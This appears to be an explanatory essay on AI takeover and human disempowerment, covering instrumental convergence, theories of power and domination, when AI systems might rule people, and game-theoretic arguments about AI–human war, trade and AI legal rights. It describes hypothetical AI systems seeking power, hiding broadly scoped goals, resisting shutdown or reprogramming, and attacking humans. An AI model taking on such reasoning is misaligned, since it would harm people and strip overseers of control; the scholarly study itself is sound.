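# What human disempowerment by AI could mean, and how each form relates to AI takeover

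## What do "AI takeover" and "power" mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. Much of the debate about whether advanced AI could lead to catastrophe concerns this possibility. The definition has two parts: AI systems gain substantial power (AI empowerment), and humans lose power (human disempowerment). These are separate claims, because a person could accept that AI systems will become very powerful and still doubt that humans would lose power as a result.

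This definition comes from the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. The word "actively" matters because Bales distinguishes takeover from two other cases in which people lose power but AI systems do not seize it. In one, a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else. In the other, AI spreads into so many corners of life that people struggle to understand the world and shape what happens in it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, has a more vivid definition. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano used "takeover" to mean a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

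Most writing on takeover argues that AI systems could gain great power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reviewed the usual reasons. Future systems might far surpass people at tasks that bring power, such as developing military technology or profiting from the stock market. Software is easy to copy, so there could soon be a great many such systems. People might also hand power to AI systems because the systems do useful work, as an army might give AI control of its drones.

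Human disempowerment tends to get less argument and is sometimes assumed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), whose subject is a trade-off between two kinds of risk, stipulates an artificial general intelligence able to dominate humanity, adds that it would have good reason to disempower humanity, and concludes that it will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues in two sentences that AI systems may prefer a world where they are fully in control, and so may choose to disempower the humans who are trying to control them. These shortcuts are reasonable in works mainly about something else, but they leave open what exactly the humans would lose. Bales called the step from AI empowerment to human disempowerment comparatively neglected. He mostly assumed that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power, and asked what would follow for people.

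### Why an AI system might seek power

Bales took his working notion of power from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which gives a six-premise argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith used "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives in a given environment. Money is the obvious example, but computing technology and energy generation also qualify because they are useful for almost any large project.

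The phrase "in a given environment" matters because something can be a form of power in one environment and not in another. In one of Carlsmith's examples, OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Neither team had any direct incentive to touch the objects, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders even locked a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. A ramp is useless to most agents in most places, but in that game it strongly affected who won, so there it was a form of power.

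The general idea behind the example is instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In 2012, Nick Bostrom, building on work by Stephen Omohundro, proposed that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bales and colleagues point out that an AI system whose final goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. Money would also be useful to a system whose goal was to cure a disease or win a war. Bales adds that because more money typically helps more, such a system might pursue very large sums where a modest one would seem enough. Carlsmith's list of convergent goals, which follows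 Bostrom's, also includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and developing technology.

An AI could seek power without wanting to dominate anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI system that manages a company's supply chain and would acquire resources and keep its options open simply because this helps it do the job. Carlsmith suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking", since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one.

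*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more exact version. It considers an agent that always chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, and supposes that nobody knows what the agent ultimately wants. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function (its ranking of outcomes, with numbers attached) at random. The draw must favour no outcome over any other, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probability the same, and it must give every region of possible utility functions some chance. Roughly, a goal is then convergent if an agent with randomly drawn final goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power passes this kind of test under several definitions. He also proves that, without knowing something about the agent's final goals, one often cannot say which of two options gives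 it more power. For example, whether a shipping fleet gives more power than a television network depends on what one wants to do. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's formulation does not separate these two claims. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. An agent might also pursue some power without pursuing so much that humanity would end up permanently disempowered. Carlsmith had considered a similar objection from human behaviour, and replied that people's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances. Few devote their lives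 to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. That reply does not answer Thorstad's bank example, since picking up a cheque wrongs nobody. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about advanced AI systems, which could turn out to be false of the systems people build.

### Power-to, power-over and power-with

Carlsmith's definition is one of many. Political theorists have long disagreed about the concept of power. Amy Allen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) that one of their main disputes is whether power is the ability to act or a form of control over other people.

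Power-to is the ability to act. Hanna Pitkin, who defended this reading in 1972, noted that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". On her account, power is anything that makes somebody able to do something. Peter Morriss similarly defined power as a disposition, a potential that its owner might never use. A woman who learns to drive gains power-to, and she still has it when she isn't driving. Bales uses the term for the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, so a single skill adds only a little.

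Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. The standard source, *The Concept of Power* by the political scientist Dahl (1957), explains it with traffic. A man on a street corner who "commands" all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them all to turn at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead, and they turn.

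Dahl turned this into a measure. Let p₁ be the probability that the second party does something if the first party acts in a certain way, and p₂ the probability that the second party does it if the first party does not act. The amount of power is the difference:

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to about 99%. The threat gives Dahl a power of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 over Jones's holiday reading. A polite request that left the chance at 1% would give Dahl no power over it.

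Dahl restricted the relation to people and human groups, which he said gave him enough to do, but the same calculation could be applied to an AI system in the policeman's place. The measure also does not depend on what the first party intends, so a system could have a good deal of power over people in Dahl's sense without having anything like a plan to control them.

The third notion, power-with, is the ability to act with others towards shared ends. Bales takes it from an earlier paper by Allen, but the idea is older. The management theorist Mary Parker Follett contrasted power-with and power-over in the first half of the twentieth century, and Hannah Arendt described power as the human ability "to act in concert". For example, villagers who form a volunteer fire brigade can put out a barn fire that none of them could put out alone. They have this ability as a group, and would lose it if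 they stopped helping one another.

Theorists disagree about how power-to and power-over relate. Some, including Allen, treat power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin thought the two were fundamentally different concepts. In practice, a single resource often provides both. A rich man can use his money to sail around the world and to hire a crew who would rather have stayed at home.

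Carlsmith's definition is a definition of power-to, as Bales observes, since it concerns what an agent can achieve and doesn't mention power over anyone else. It is close to Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century definition of a person's power as the "present means" to obtain some future good. So the power that AI systems will seek, according to arguments from instrumental convergence, is in the first instance power-to.

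### Broadly and narrowly scoped goals

How much power-to a system has reason to seek depends on the scope of its goals. A goal is broadly scoped if it covers long periods and large scales, so that more resources are nearly always useful for achieving it, and narrowly scoped otherwise. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system. It might have the broad goal of making as much money as possible, with no constraints on when or how, or the narrow goal of advising, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade. A faster data feed might help the system achieve the narrow goal, but a continent's worth of factories would not help within that minute.

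Even a small task can give an AI system reason to seek a great deal of power if the system cares about minuscule improvements in its chance of success, because it can always run one more check or guard against one more threat. Bales counts a goal as narrowly scoped only if the system does not care about improvements that small.

The scope of a system's objectives is separate from its ability. A system could be far better than any human at judging trades and still have no objective beyond the next minute. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) still uses the term, describing the fear that future systems will have "broadly-scoped" objectives and hide them from humans until they can pursue them without interference.

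### What humans might lose

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. Domination means that another party has illegitimate power over people. It is potential if that party only holds the power and active if it uses it. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a flourishing day-to-day life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is much broader than losing the vote.

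These do not always occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans remain numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Christiano defines takeover as AI systems making the important decisions with nobody able to stop them. This also amounts to disenfranchisement, and probably to potential domination, but the definition does not specify what daily life would be like.

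Some other losses, such as the loss of understanding, fit the scheme less neatly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) considers a state where AI systems play a dominant role in drafting and interpreting the law, and citizens come to live under rules they cannot meaningfully understand without AI assistance. These citizens might live comfortably, and perhaps no AI system is making them do anything, but they have lost some of their ability to find their way in their own society.

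Another case is being steered by advice. Bales mentions in a note that AI systems might shape people's preferences and beliefs and so influence civilisation indirectly. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. It is also hard to classify as domination. Someone who asks an AI system whether to take a job, and then follows its answer, has made the decision herself. But by Dahl's measure the system may have considerable power over her, because she might well have chosen differently had she not asked. It is much harder to say whether that power is illegitimate, particularly if the advice was good.

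## If AI systems gain power, must humans lose it?

The shortest argument from AI empowerment to human disempowerment assumes that one party can gain power only if another loses it. Bales discusses an argument of this kind, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whenever one party gains power, some other party loses power.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. Therefore, humans will lose power.

The first step is a very old idea. *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?* (Read, 2012) cites the historian Benedict Anderson's account of ancient Javanese culture, in which people believed that the amount of power in the universe was constant, so one person could concentrate it only if there was less elsewhere. Anderson thought that even in Europe, the view that the amount can change probably did not arise until the Industrial Revolution.

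The conclusion does not strictly follow from the two premises, because those who lose power could be animals or aliens. Bales mentions this in a note but does not rely on it. If AI systems gained power and others lost it, both on a large scale, humans would probably be among the losers. Bales thinks the main problem is that "power" has different meanings in the two premises.

### Why the simple argument fails

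Bales says a kind of power has a "dual nature" if one party's gaining it always disempowers another. Domination has a dual nature because it requires someone to dominate, and whoever is dominated is disempowered. Legitimate power-over is different, since a coach who directs a willing team does not disempower the players. So the first step is true if "power" means domination.

One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The researcher becomes rich and can do many things that were impossible before, and the patients can also do more because they are healthy. If an AI system discovered the cure and earned the money, the patients would benefit in the same way.

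The second step is about power-to, the kind of power that instrumental convergence gives AI systems a reason to seek. The argument is then that domination always disempowers someone, that AI systems will acquire power-to, and that humans will therefore lose power. This is an equivocation, because "power" means domination in the first step and power-to in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

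Much of the older literature calls power "zero-sum" where Bales speaks of a dual nature. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero. Bales avoids the term because it would commit him to more than he needs. He would have to show that one party gains the same thing the other loses, or else measure the gains and losses on a common scale and add them up. Dahl's measure gives his threat a power of 0.98 over Jones's holiday reading, but it gives no figure for what Jones lost, which could be one afternoon or the whole holiday. If two officials each hold compromising letters about the other, each has illegitimate power over the other, and so has gained power in one way and lost it in another. That fits the dual nature of domination, but it is hard to say what the sum would be, or why it should be zero.

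### Two better arguments

Bales thinks the failure of the simple argument is informative, because there are two ways to repair it.

One way to argue that humans would lose power is to show that AI systems will come to dominate people. Human disempowerment would follow because domination empowers one party and disempowers the other. Someone making this argument must show that systems that want power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, would also want power over people and would hold it illegitimately.

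The other is to show that AI systems would harm people while getting or using power-to. Getting it often means acquiring resources. Sometimes this harms nobody. For example, a company that invents a new mining technology may increase the supply of a metal for everyone. But a system could steal resources if that were easier than producing them, or it could use up the limited deposits that are easy to reach, leaving people with the harder ones.

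On the use of power-to, Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who changes the physical world usually changes the conditions in which other people live. Someone who plants trees or poisons a forest determines what later generations can do there. An AI system that dammed a river to generate electricity might leave farmers downstream without water, even if it never gave them an order or took them into account.

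This second argument does not require domination, so it could apply even to AI systems that do not try to control anyone. But it does not show that human losses are inevitable. Whether humans lose power depends on how AI systems get their power and what they do with it, which are empirical questions. For example, an AI system could gain a lot of power-to from the cancer cure without taking anything from anyone.

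### Is power-to always relative?

A defender of the simple argument could reply that when one party gains power-to, others lose it, because what matters is always how much one has compared with others. The equivocation would then be harmless.

Hobbes came close to this view. In the *Elements of Law* he wrote that because one man's power resists another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Some modern scholars of international relations hold a similar view about states. Read quotes Robert Gilpin, who accepted that two states can both grow richer but held that one state's gain in power is always another's loss. The reasoning is that if a state's power today depends on its chance of winning a future war, anything that improves one side's chance must reduce the other's.

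This is a serious argument, and Read says we should not be quick to dismiss or embrace it. It does show that some abilities are relative. If humans and AI systems ever fought, the humans' chances would depend on how strong the AI systems were. A human army that had doubled in size would be worse off if its opponent had grown a hundredfold.

But most abilities are not abilities to win fights. Hobbes was describing people in "contention", whose efforts oppose each other, and his general definition of power in *Leviathan* does not mention opponents. The political scientist David Baldwin answered the war argument by arguing that power depends on who is trying to do what, and by what means, so a superior army can be very effective in one situation and worse than useless in another. Peter Morriss thought power was never constant-sum in itself, although in some circumstances one person can gain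 it only if another loses it. The cured cancer patients have gained one kind of power-to because they can do more with their lives, even if they have lost another kind because the company that owns the cure, or the AI system that found it, could now defeat them more easily in a war.

Jacob Stavrianos, working under the AI researcher Alex Turner, made the connection between power and conflict more exact with a result in game theory. Stavrianos defined a player's power as the reward the player could expect from the best available action, given how the others play, averaged over the goals the player might have. This is a measure of power-to. He then considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c, so that whatever one side wins the others lose. In such games the powers of the n players satisfy

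P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ ≥ c

and the two sides are equal exactly when every player is responding as well as possible to the others.

Chess shows why the total can be larger than c. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1, and a draw as a win for Black, then c is 0. When two beginners play, both make bad mistakes, and either could win easily by playing well. Each therefore has a power close to 1, and the total is close to 2. When two perfect players meet, neither makes a mistake for the other to exploit, and the total falls to 0. Stavrianos concluded that as agents get better at taking their opportunities, power becomes scarcer. If AI systems and humans were complete opponents, the power humans lost would include the chance to profit from the systems' mistakes.

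The proof covers only complete opponents. Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that players with identical rewards would each have as much power as possible. Humans and AI systems would probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Bales assumes that the systems' goals will not include human flourishing, which would make them indifferent to humans rather than opposed to them. Two indifferent parties become opponents when they want the same thing and there isn't enough of it. So whether humans lose when AI systems gain something depends largely on what the systems gain.

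### Absolute and relative loss

Suppose humans hold all of the world's resources, which we can think of as 100 units of money. AI systems then expand the economy to 10,000 units, of which humans hold 300. Humans can now buy three times as much of anything whose price has not changed, but their share of the total has fallen from 100% to 3%.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls cases like this "relative disempowerment", where people keep significant wealth in absolute terms but lose economic influence relative to AI. Whether the humans in the example are better or worse off depends on what they want to buy.

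The supply of land is fixed. Suppose leases on 1,000 plots are auctioned every year, and everyone, human or AI, spends a tenth of their resources on them. At first, humans spend 10 units and get all 1,000 plots, at 0.01 units each. Later, humans and AIs together spend 1,000 units, so each plot costs 1 unit. Humans spend 30 of those units and get 30 plots. They are three times as rich as before but lease only 3% of the land.

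In general, the amount of a good that humans can buy changes by this factor:

(growth in human resources) ÷ (growth in the price of the good)

For a good whose price is unchanged, the factor is 3 ÷ 1 = 3, and for land it is 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03. Humans can buy more of anything whose price less than triples.

Many ordinary goods fall in between because making them takes land. Suppose land rent was originally a tenth of the price of a loaf of bread. Even if robots made everything else in the loaf free, the loaf would cost ten times as much as before, and humans could buy fewer than a third as many, unless farmers learned to grow wheat on much less land. Higher prices can therefore turn a relative loss into an absolute one. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a severe version of this as "absolute disempowerment", in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities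 become harder and harder to afford in an economy that looks wealthy.

The hundredfold rise in the price of land is an assumption of the example. AI systems with little use for land would bid less for it. It also matters who owned the land to begin with, as Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows with a simple economic model. In the model, a party's share of a fixed good is a weighted average of its share of purchasing power and its share of ownership. If humans owned all 1,000 plots and collected the rent, and everyone still spent a tenth of their wealth on land, the human share would be

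0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 100% = 12.7%

Humans would then use about 127 plots and lease out the rest because they would rather have what the rent could buy. That is a much better position than having 30 plots and no rent. But the model assumes that everyone respects property rights, and the protection would disappear if AI systems could take the land.

### Which goods make an AI gain a human loss?

Land is an example of what the economist Fred Hirsch called a positional good. According to *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025), Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. Access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually income or wealth. If two homes are for sale in an attractive neighbourhood, they go to the two highest bidders, however rich the third bidder is. Tyssedal adds that competition for such goods is strictly zero-sum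 only if the supply is completely fixed. A neighbourhood can often take a few more houses without becoming a worse place to live.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economic analysis of artificial general intelligence, lists land, space, minerals and solar radiation among the things in fixed supply. It contrasts them with things people can produce more of, such as computing hardware, robots, power plants and factories. The distinction depends partly on the time scale. Microchips could be a bottleneck for some years, until manufacturers build more chip factories. During that time, a chip that goes to an AI company is one that a hospital can't have.

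Philosophers often use "positional good" in a different sense, which Tyssedal credits to Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift. In this sense, a good's value to its owner depends on how much of it the owner has compared with others. Their examples include education, legal representation and the means of political influence. If a tenant's landlord starts using a far better AI lawyer in a dispute between them, the tenant becomes less likely to win, even though the tenant's own lawyer knows as much law and charges the same fee as before. Nobody has outbid the tenant for anything. Military strength works similarly, so the argument about war is persuasive within its limits.

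An AI gain tends to be a human loss when both want something whose supply cannot grow much, or when a thing is useful only for doing better than someone else. Both sides can gain when the thing is medicine, robots or scientific knowledge. It is hard to say how much of human power belongs in each group, but the things useful only for doing better than someone else include some that people would most need in a conflict with AI systems.

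That total power can grow is therefore only partly reassuring. Read discusses the sociologist Michael Mann's account of the first states, which arose around 3000 BC in Mesopotamia, Egypt and elsewhere. These states organised people on a new scale, which greatly increased what their populations could do together. But Mann speculated that the average person lost a great deal, because people who had once been able to move away were now trapped under the rule of an elite.

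Humans can also lose power without anyone else gaining it. The sociologist Talcott Parsons compared political power to bank credit, which depends on trust. In a bank run, too many depositors try to withdraw their savings at once and the credit system collapses, leaving less credit for everyone. Parsons thought that the McCarthyism of the 1950s had done something similar to political power in the United States, by destroying trust that legitimate government needed. Similarly, people might lose power because the world had become too complex for them to understand and steer, without any AI system gaining power as a result.

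## When would AI systems rule over people, and would they have reason to?

The argument that AI systems would come to dominate people requires an account of what makes power over people illegitimate. Showing that AI systems would use such power also requires identifying a motive for them to do so, since ruling people takes effort.

### What makes power over people illegitimate?

In Amy Allen's example of legitimate power-over, a basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays each position. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to develop their skills, help them bond and further their careers. A slaveholder also decides how other people spend their days, and a theory of domination should explain how the slaveholder's power differs from the coach's.

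The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the most influential explanation, drawing on an old republican tradition that defines freedom as having no master. In his view, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. He first called power arbitrary if it did not have to track the interests of the people under it, as they see those interests. He now prefers to say that those people do not control the power. Players who can quit, or persuade the club to replace the coach, have some control of this kind, while enslaved people have none.

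The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a less demanding test from the earlier work of Frank Lovett, another republican. By this test, power stops being arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it, whoever wrote the rules. Lovett accepted that even apartheid South Africa might have stopped dominating people, though not oppressing them, if it had strictly followed explicit rules. Suppose AI systems published a legal code for humans and never departed from it. People could plan their lives around the code, which is worth something, but they would have no say in its contents. This is clearly domination by Pettit's test, but might not be by Lovett's earlier one.

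Another question is whether power is legitimate if the people under it benefit from it. Suppose an AI system wants a chain of data centres, for a purpose no human shares, and pays builders three times the usual wage to build them. The builders benefit, but the system is not exercising its power for their benefit, since it would pay them less if the work got done just as fast. Bales finds two views of such cases in Allen's work. On the first, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit, so the system dominates the builders. On the second, power is not domination if the person in fact benefits. Bales prefers the first view, and would weigh the harm of the domination against the good of the wages.

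That view seems too broad, because most human employers also pay people for the employer's own ends. Lovett's early work suggests a better test. He argued that someone who can easily find an equally good job depends too little on an employer to be dominated. The builders can leave for another job if the AI system is one employer among many, but not if it owns every construction firm in the country, however high their wage is this year.

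Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan hold that domination also requires a social order that treats the power as rightful, so a mugger may coerce his victim without dominating him. By this standard, AI systems that ruled people by force alone, with nobody regarding their rule as legitimate, would not dominate anyone. But those people would have lost just as much control over their lives, so whether the rule counts as domination matters little to the question of disempowerment.

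### Does unused power already dominate?

A slaveholder may be lazy or kind and leave the people he enslaves alone for years. Pettit and other republican theorists say that he still dominates them, because they can act freely only as long as he allows it. Such power can affect people's behaviour even if it is never used against them. A worker who has seen her boss fire colleagues at will may do whatever he tells her, even if he has never threatened her.

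Critics reply that this makes domination far too common. A strong man could overpower most of his neighbours. Marilyn Friedman pointed out that a persuasive person could talk gullible people out of their savings, and that even a well-meaning carer could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If all these people dominate others, domination is an ordinary part of life and hardly worth complaining about. Republicans can answer by counting only the power that someone could use without serious risk of punishment. That excludes many everyday cases, including the carer, who would probably go to prison. AI systems that had taken over would still count as dominating people, since nobody could punish them.

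Katz's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is harder to answer. Suppose Columbus had sailed along the edges of the New World and never landed. Europeans would still have had the power to destroy the societies there, but it would be odd to call this a history of European domination. The example suggests that people mainly object to the harm the powerful do. But those societies might never have known about the ships, whereas people living alongside much more powerful AI systems would probably know about them and might adjust their behaviour as the worker does.

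### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's theory to AI in 2023. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) reconstructs his argument, which starts from a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that if we are lucky, superintelligent machines might "keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that this would be a bad outcome even if the machines were kind, because a kind owner still decides how a pet lives. The machines could interfere in people's choices whenever they liked, and people would have no control over whether they did.

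Sparrow considers an AI system that asks people what they want and then acts on their answers. Good governments do this too, but their citizens can ultimately overthrow them, and Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. He also doubts that designers could make it incapable of acting against human interests, and questions whether something that cannot form certain desires would still be a genuine agent. He then applies what Pettit calls the eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. Free people can do this with each other, but Sparrow argues that nobody could do it with a superintelligence.

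Luck accepts much of this but denies that it settles whether such an AI system would be bad. He points out that the same reasoning would show that we should not want God to exist, since even a perfectly good God could interfere in our lives and nobody could remove him. Anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might rival it. An AI system that could act against human interests would stop the attack, and that future is better than one in which it couldn't. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy.

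Luck's reply concerns whether domination would be bad, so it doesn't challenge Sparrow's claim that domination would exist. It also depends on the ruler being good. Philosophers can define God as good, but they would need some other way to establish that an AI system is good, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

Bales mentions two ways to resist the claim itself. One is that AI systems might build institutions that limit what their members can do to people, or that make their power legitimate, perhaps because some systems cared about human flourishing and wanted to protect people from the rest. Such institutions could prevent any single AI system from dominating people, but it is less clear that they would prevent collective domination. Republicans generally deny that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves.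 If a slave state forbids owners to whip, enslaved people are safer from each owner but still live under laws that the owners make and could repeal. On Pettit's view, domination by AI systems would end only if their institutions gave people some real control, such as a veto that the AI systems could not remove.

The other way is to deny that power disempowers anyone when it is held but not used. Bales does not try to refute this view, and suggests that people who accept it set domination aside and look at the other forms of disempowerment. He concentrates on active domination, where it is much less obvious what AI systems would do.

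### Why rule people at all?

Bales gives two reasons why an AI system seeking power-to might want power over people. The first is their labour, because a system that can direct people's physical and mental work can achieve more than it could alone. The second is safety, because people who are free to act might shut the system down or build a competitor that could threaten it.

The second motive need not lead to harsh rule. Governments already keep individuals away from some dangerous technologies without controlling the rest of their lives, and an AI system might need to do little more. How much control it would want depends on the scope of its goals, because a system with very broad goals might want to prevent even a slight risk of human interference.

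Both motives also depend on how capable the AI system is. A system that is too weak cannot gain power over people. A system strong enough to do every job better than people and have nothing to fear from them has little reason to rule them. Bales calls the range between these the Goldilocks zone, where a system can rule people but still needs their work or fears their resistance.

There is a fairly simple argument that some AI system will at some point be able to rule people but still need them. If capabilities improve more or less continuously, AI systems will pass through this stage as they go from being too weak to rule people to being too strong to need them. Uneven abilities would also be enough. For example, a system that could break into any computer network but had few robots might be able to coerce people while still needing them to repair its power stations.

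The argument from continuity works only if there is a zone in which AI systems are able to rule people and still have reason to. There may be no such zone. Bales points out that any system able to exert substantial power over people might already be so capable that it had little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. If there were many AI systems at different levels of capability, some would probably fall in the zone. That doesn't settle whether they would rule people, because the most capable systems might decide what happens to people, and those in the zone might prefer to use other AI systems as workers.

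The upper end of the zone may be higher than this suggests. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that people could remain useful to AI systems that are better than them at everything. For example, Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

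Suppose an AI system has the goal of discovering as many prime numbers as possible and is short of computer chips. Controlling repair robots would use computing time that it could otherwise use to find primes. It may do better to have people maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. The argument would fail if the system were short of energy instead, because people need energy and the system could do the same job with less. So whether a very capable system still has a use for human labour depends on what it is short of as well as how capable it is.

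Salib and Goldstein offer comparative advantage as a reason for AI systems to trade with people. But it is equally a reason to force people to work, as slaveholders did, because it explains why an AI system might want people's labour but not how it would get it.

Even if AI systems did rule people for either reason, their rule might be temporary. Bales suggests that a system might leave people alone once they no longer posed a threat or offered opportunities. This is more likely if the system's goals are narrow. However, a system with no use for people would also have one less reason not to harm them.

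### Would force work better than trade?

An AI system that wants people's labour could pay for it, and one that fears people could give them reasons to stay peaceful. Bales compares this to a country's choice between war and trade. A country can try to seize what another produces, or it can trade for it. Trade is often better even for a selfish country, because wars are expensive and the attacker may lose.

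An AI system that used force would run similar risks. People might retaliate by trying to shut it down, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled. Even if these were less sophisticated than the attacker, they would reduce its advantage. If several powerful AI systems were competing, people could also ally with some against others.

Salib and Goldstein use a simple calculation to show how war destroys resources that both sides could share. Suppose a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% from fighting. If they don't fight, they can divide the full 100%, so any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both than war.

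By the same calculation, peace might still leave humans with little. If the AI systems had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 0.95 × 80% = 76% of the resources from war, and humans could expect 4%. Both sides would do better than war under any peaceful division that gave humans between 4% and 24%. If the AI systems could win without destroying anything, no peaceful division would be better than war for both sides.

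Some evidence from human societies suggests that trade makes peace more likely. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. They also cite a randomised experiment in which Israelis who received the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Bales cites a 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many countries can raise it. A country with many trading partners depends less on peace with any one of them. Bales infers that trade with people might do most to prevent conflict in a world with just one advanced AI system.

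If there are many AI systems, people can find allies among them, but each system can also find other trading partners and so has less to lose by attacking people. With a single AI system, people would be more valuable as trading partners, but no other system could help them if it attacked anyway. It is hard to say which world would be safer.

### Could legal rights for AI make force less attractive?

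Salib and Goldstein think that today's law pushes AI systems and humans towards conflict. AI systems are the property of companies, which have good reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals only partly match their own. A system that can reason strategically would expect this and resist, which would give people a stronger reason to act against it. Salib and Goldstein model this with pairs of invented payoffs, in which the first number is what the AI systems get and the second is what humans get.

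| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI systems leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The AI systems do better by attacking whatever humans do, because they get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. The same is true of humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

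Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. They argue that a right not to be deleted, though an obvious remedy, would be unreliable. Such a right transfers something from humans to AI systems, so humans would always have a reason to take it back, and the AI systems would know this.

The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make many small bargains that a court could enforce, such as an AI system designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each such exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack, and the two can keep trading.

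Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, meaning the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth

3 ÷ (1 − δ)

and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is greater than 0.9994. The same formula applies if δ is the chance that trade survives from one exchange to the next. So if there were more than a 0.06% chance each time that trade would end for good, no number of exchanges would make peace worth more than a surprise attack. Since an exchange could be a single small sale, this might not be hard to satisfy. But it shows that the result depends on both sides expecting to need each other for a long time.

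Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace is not guaranteed. Each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems rights would help here too, by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

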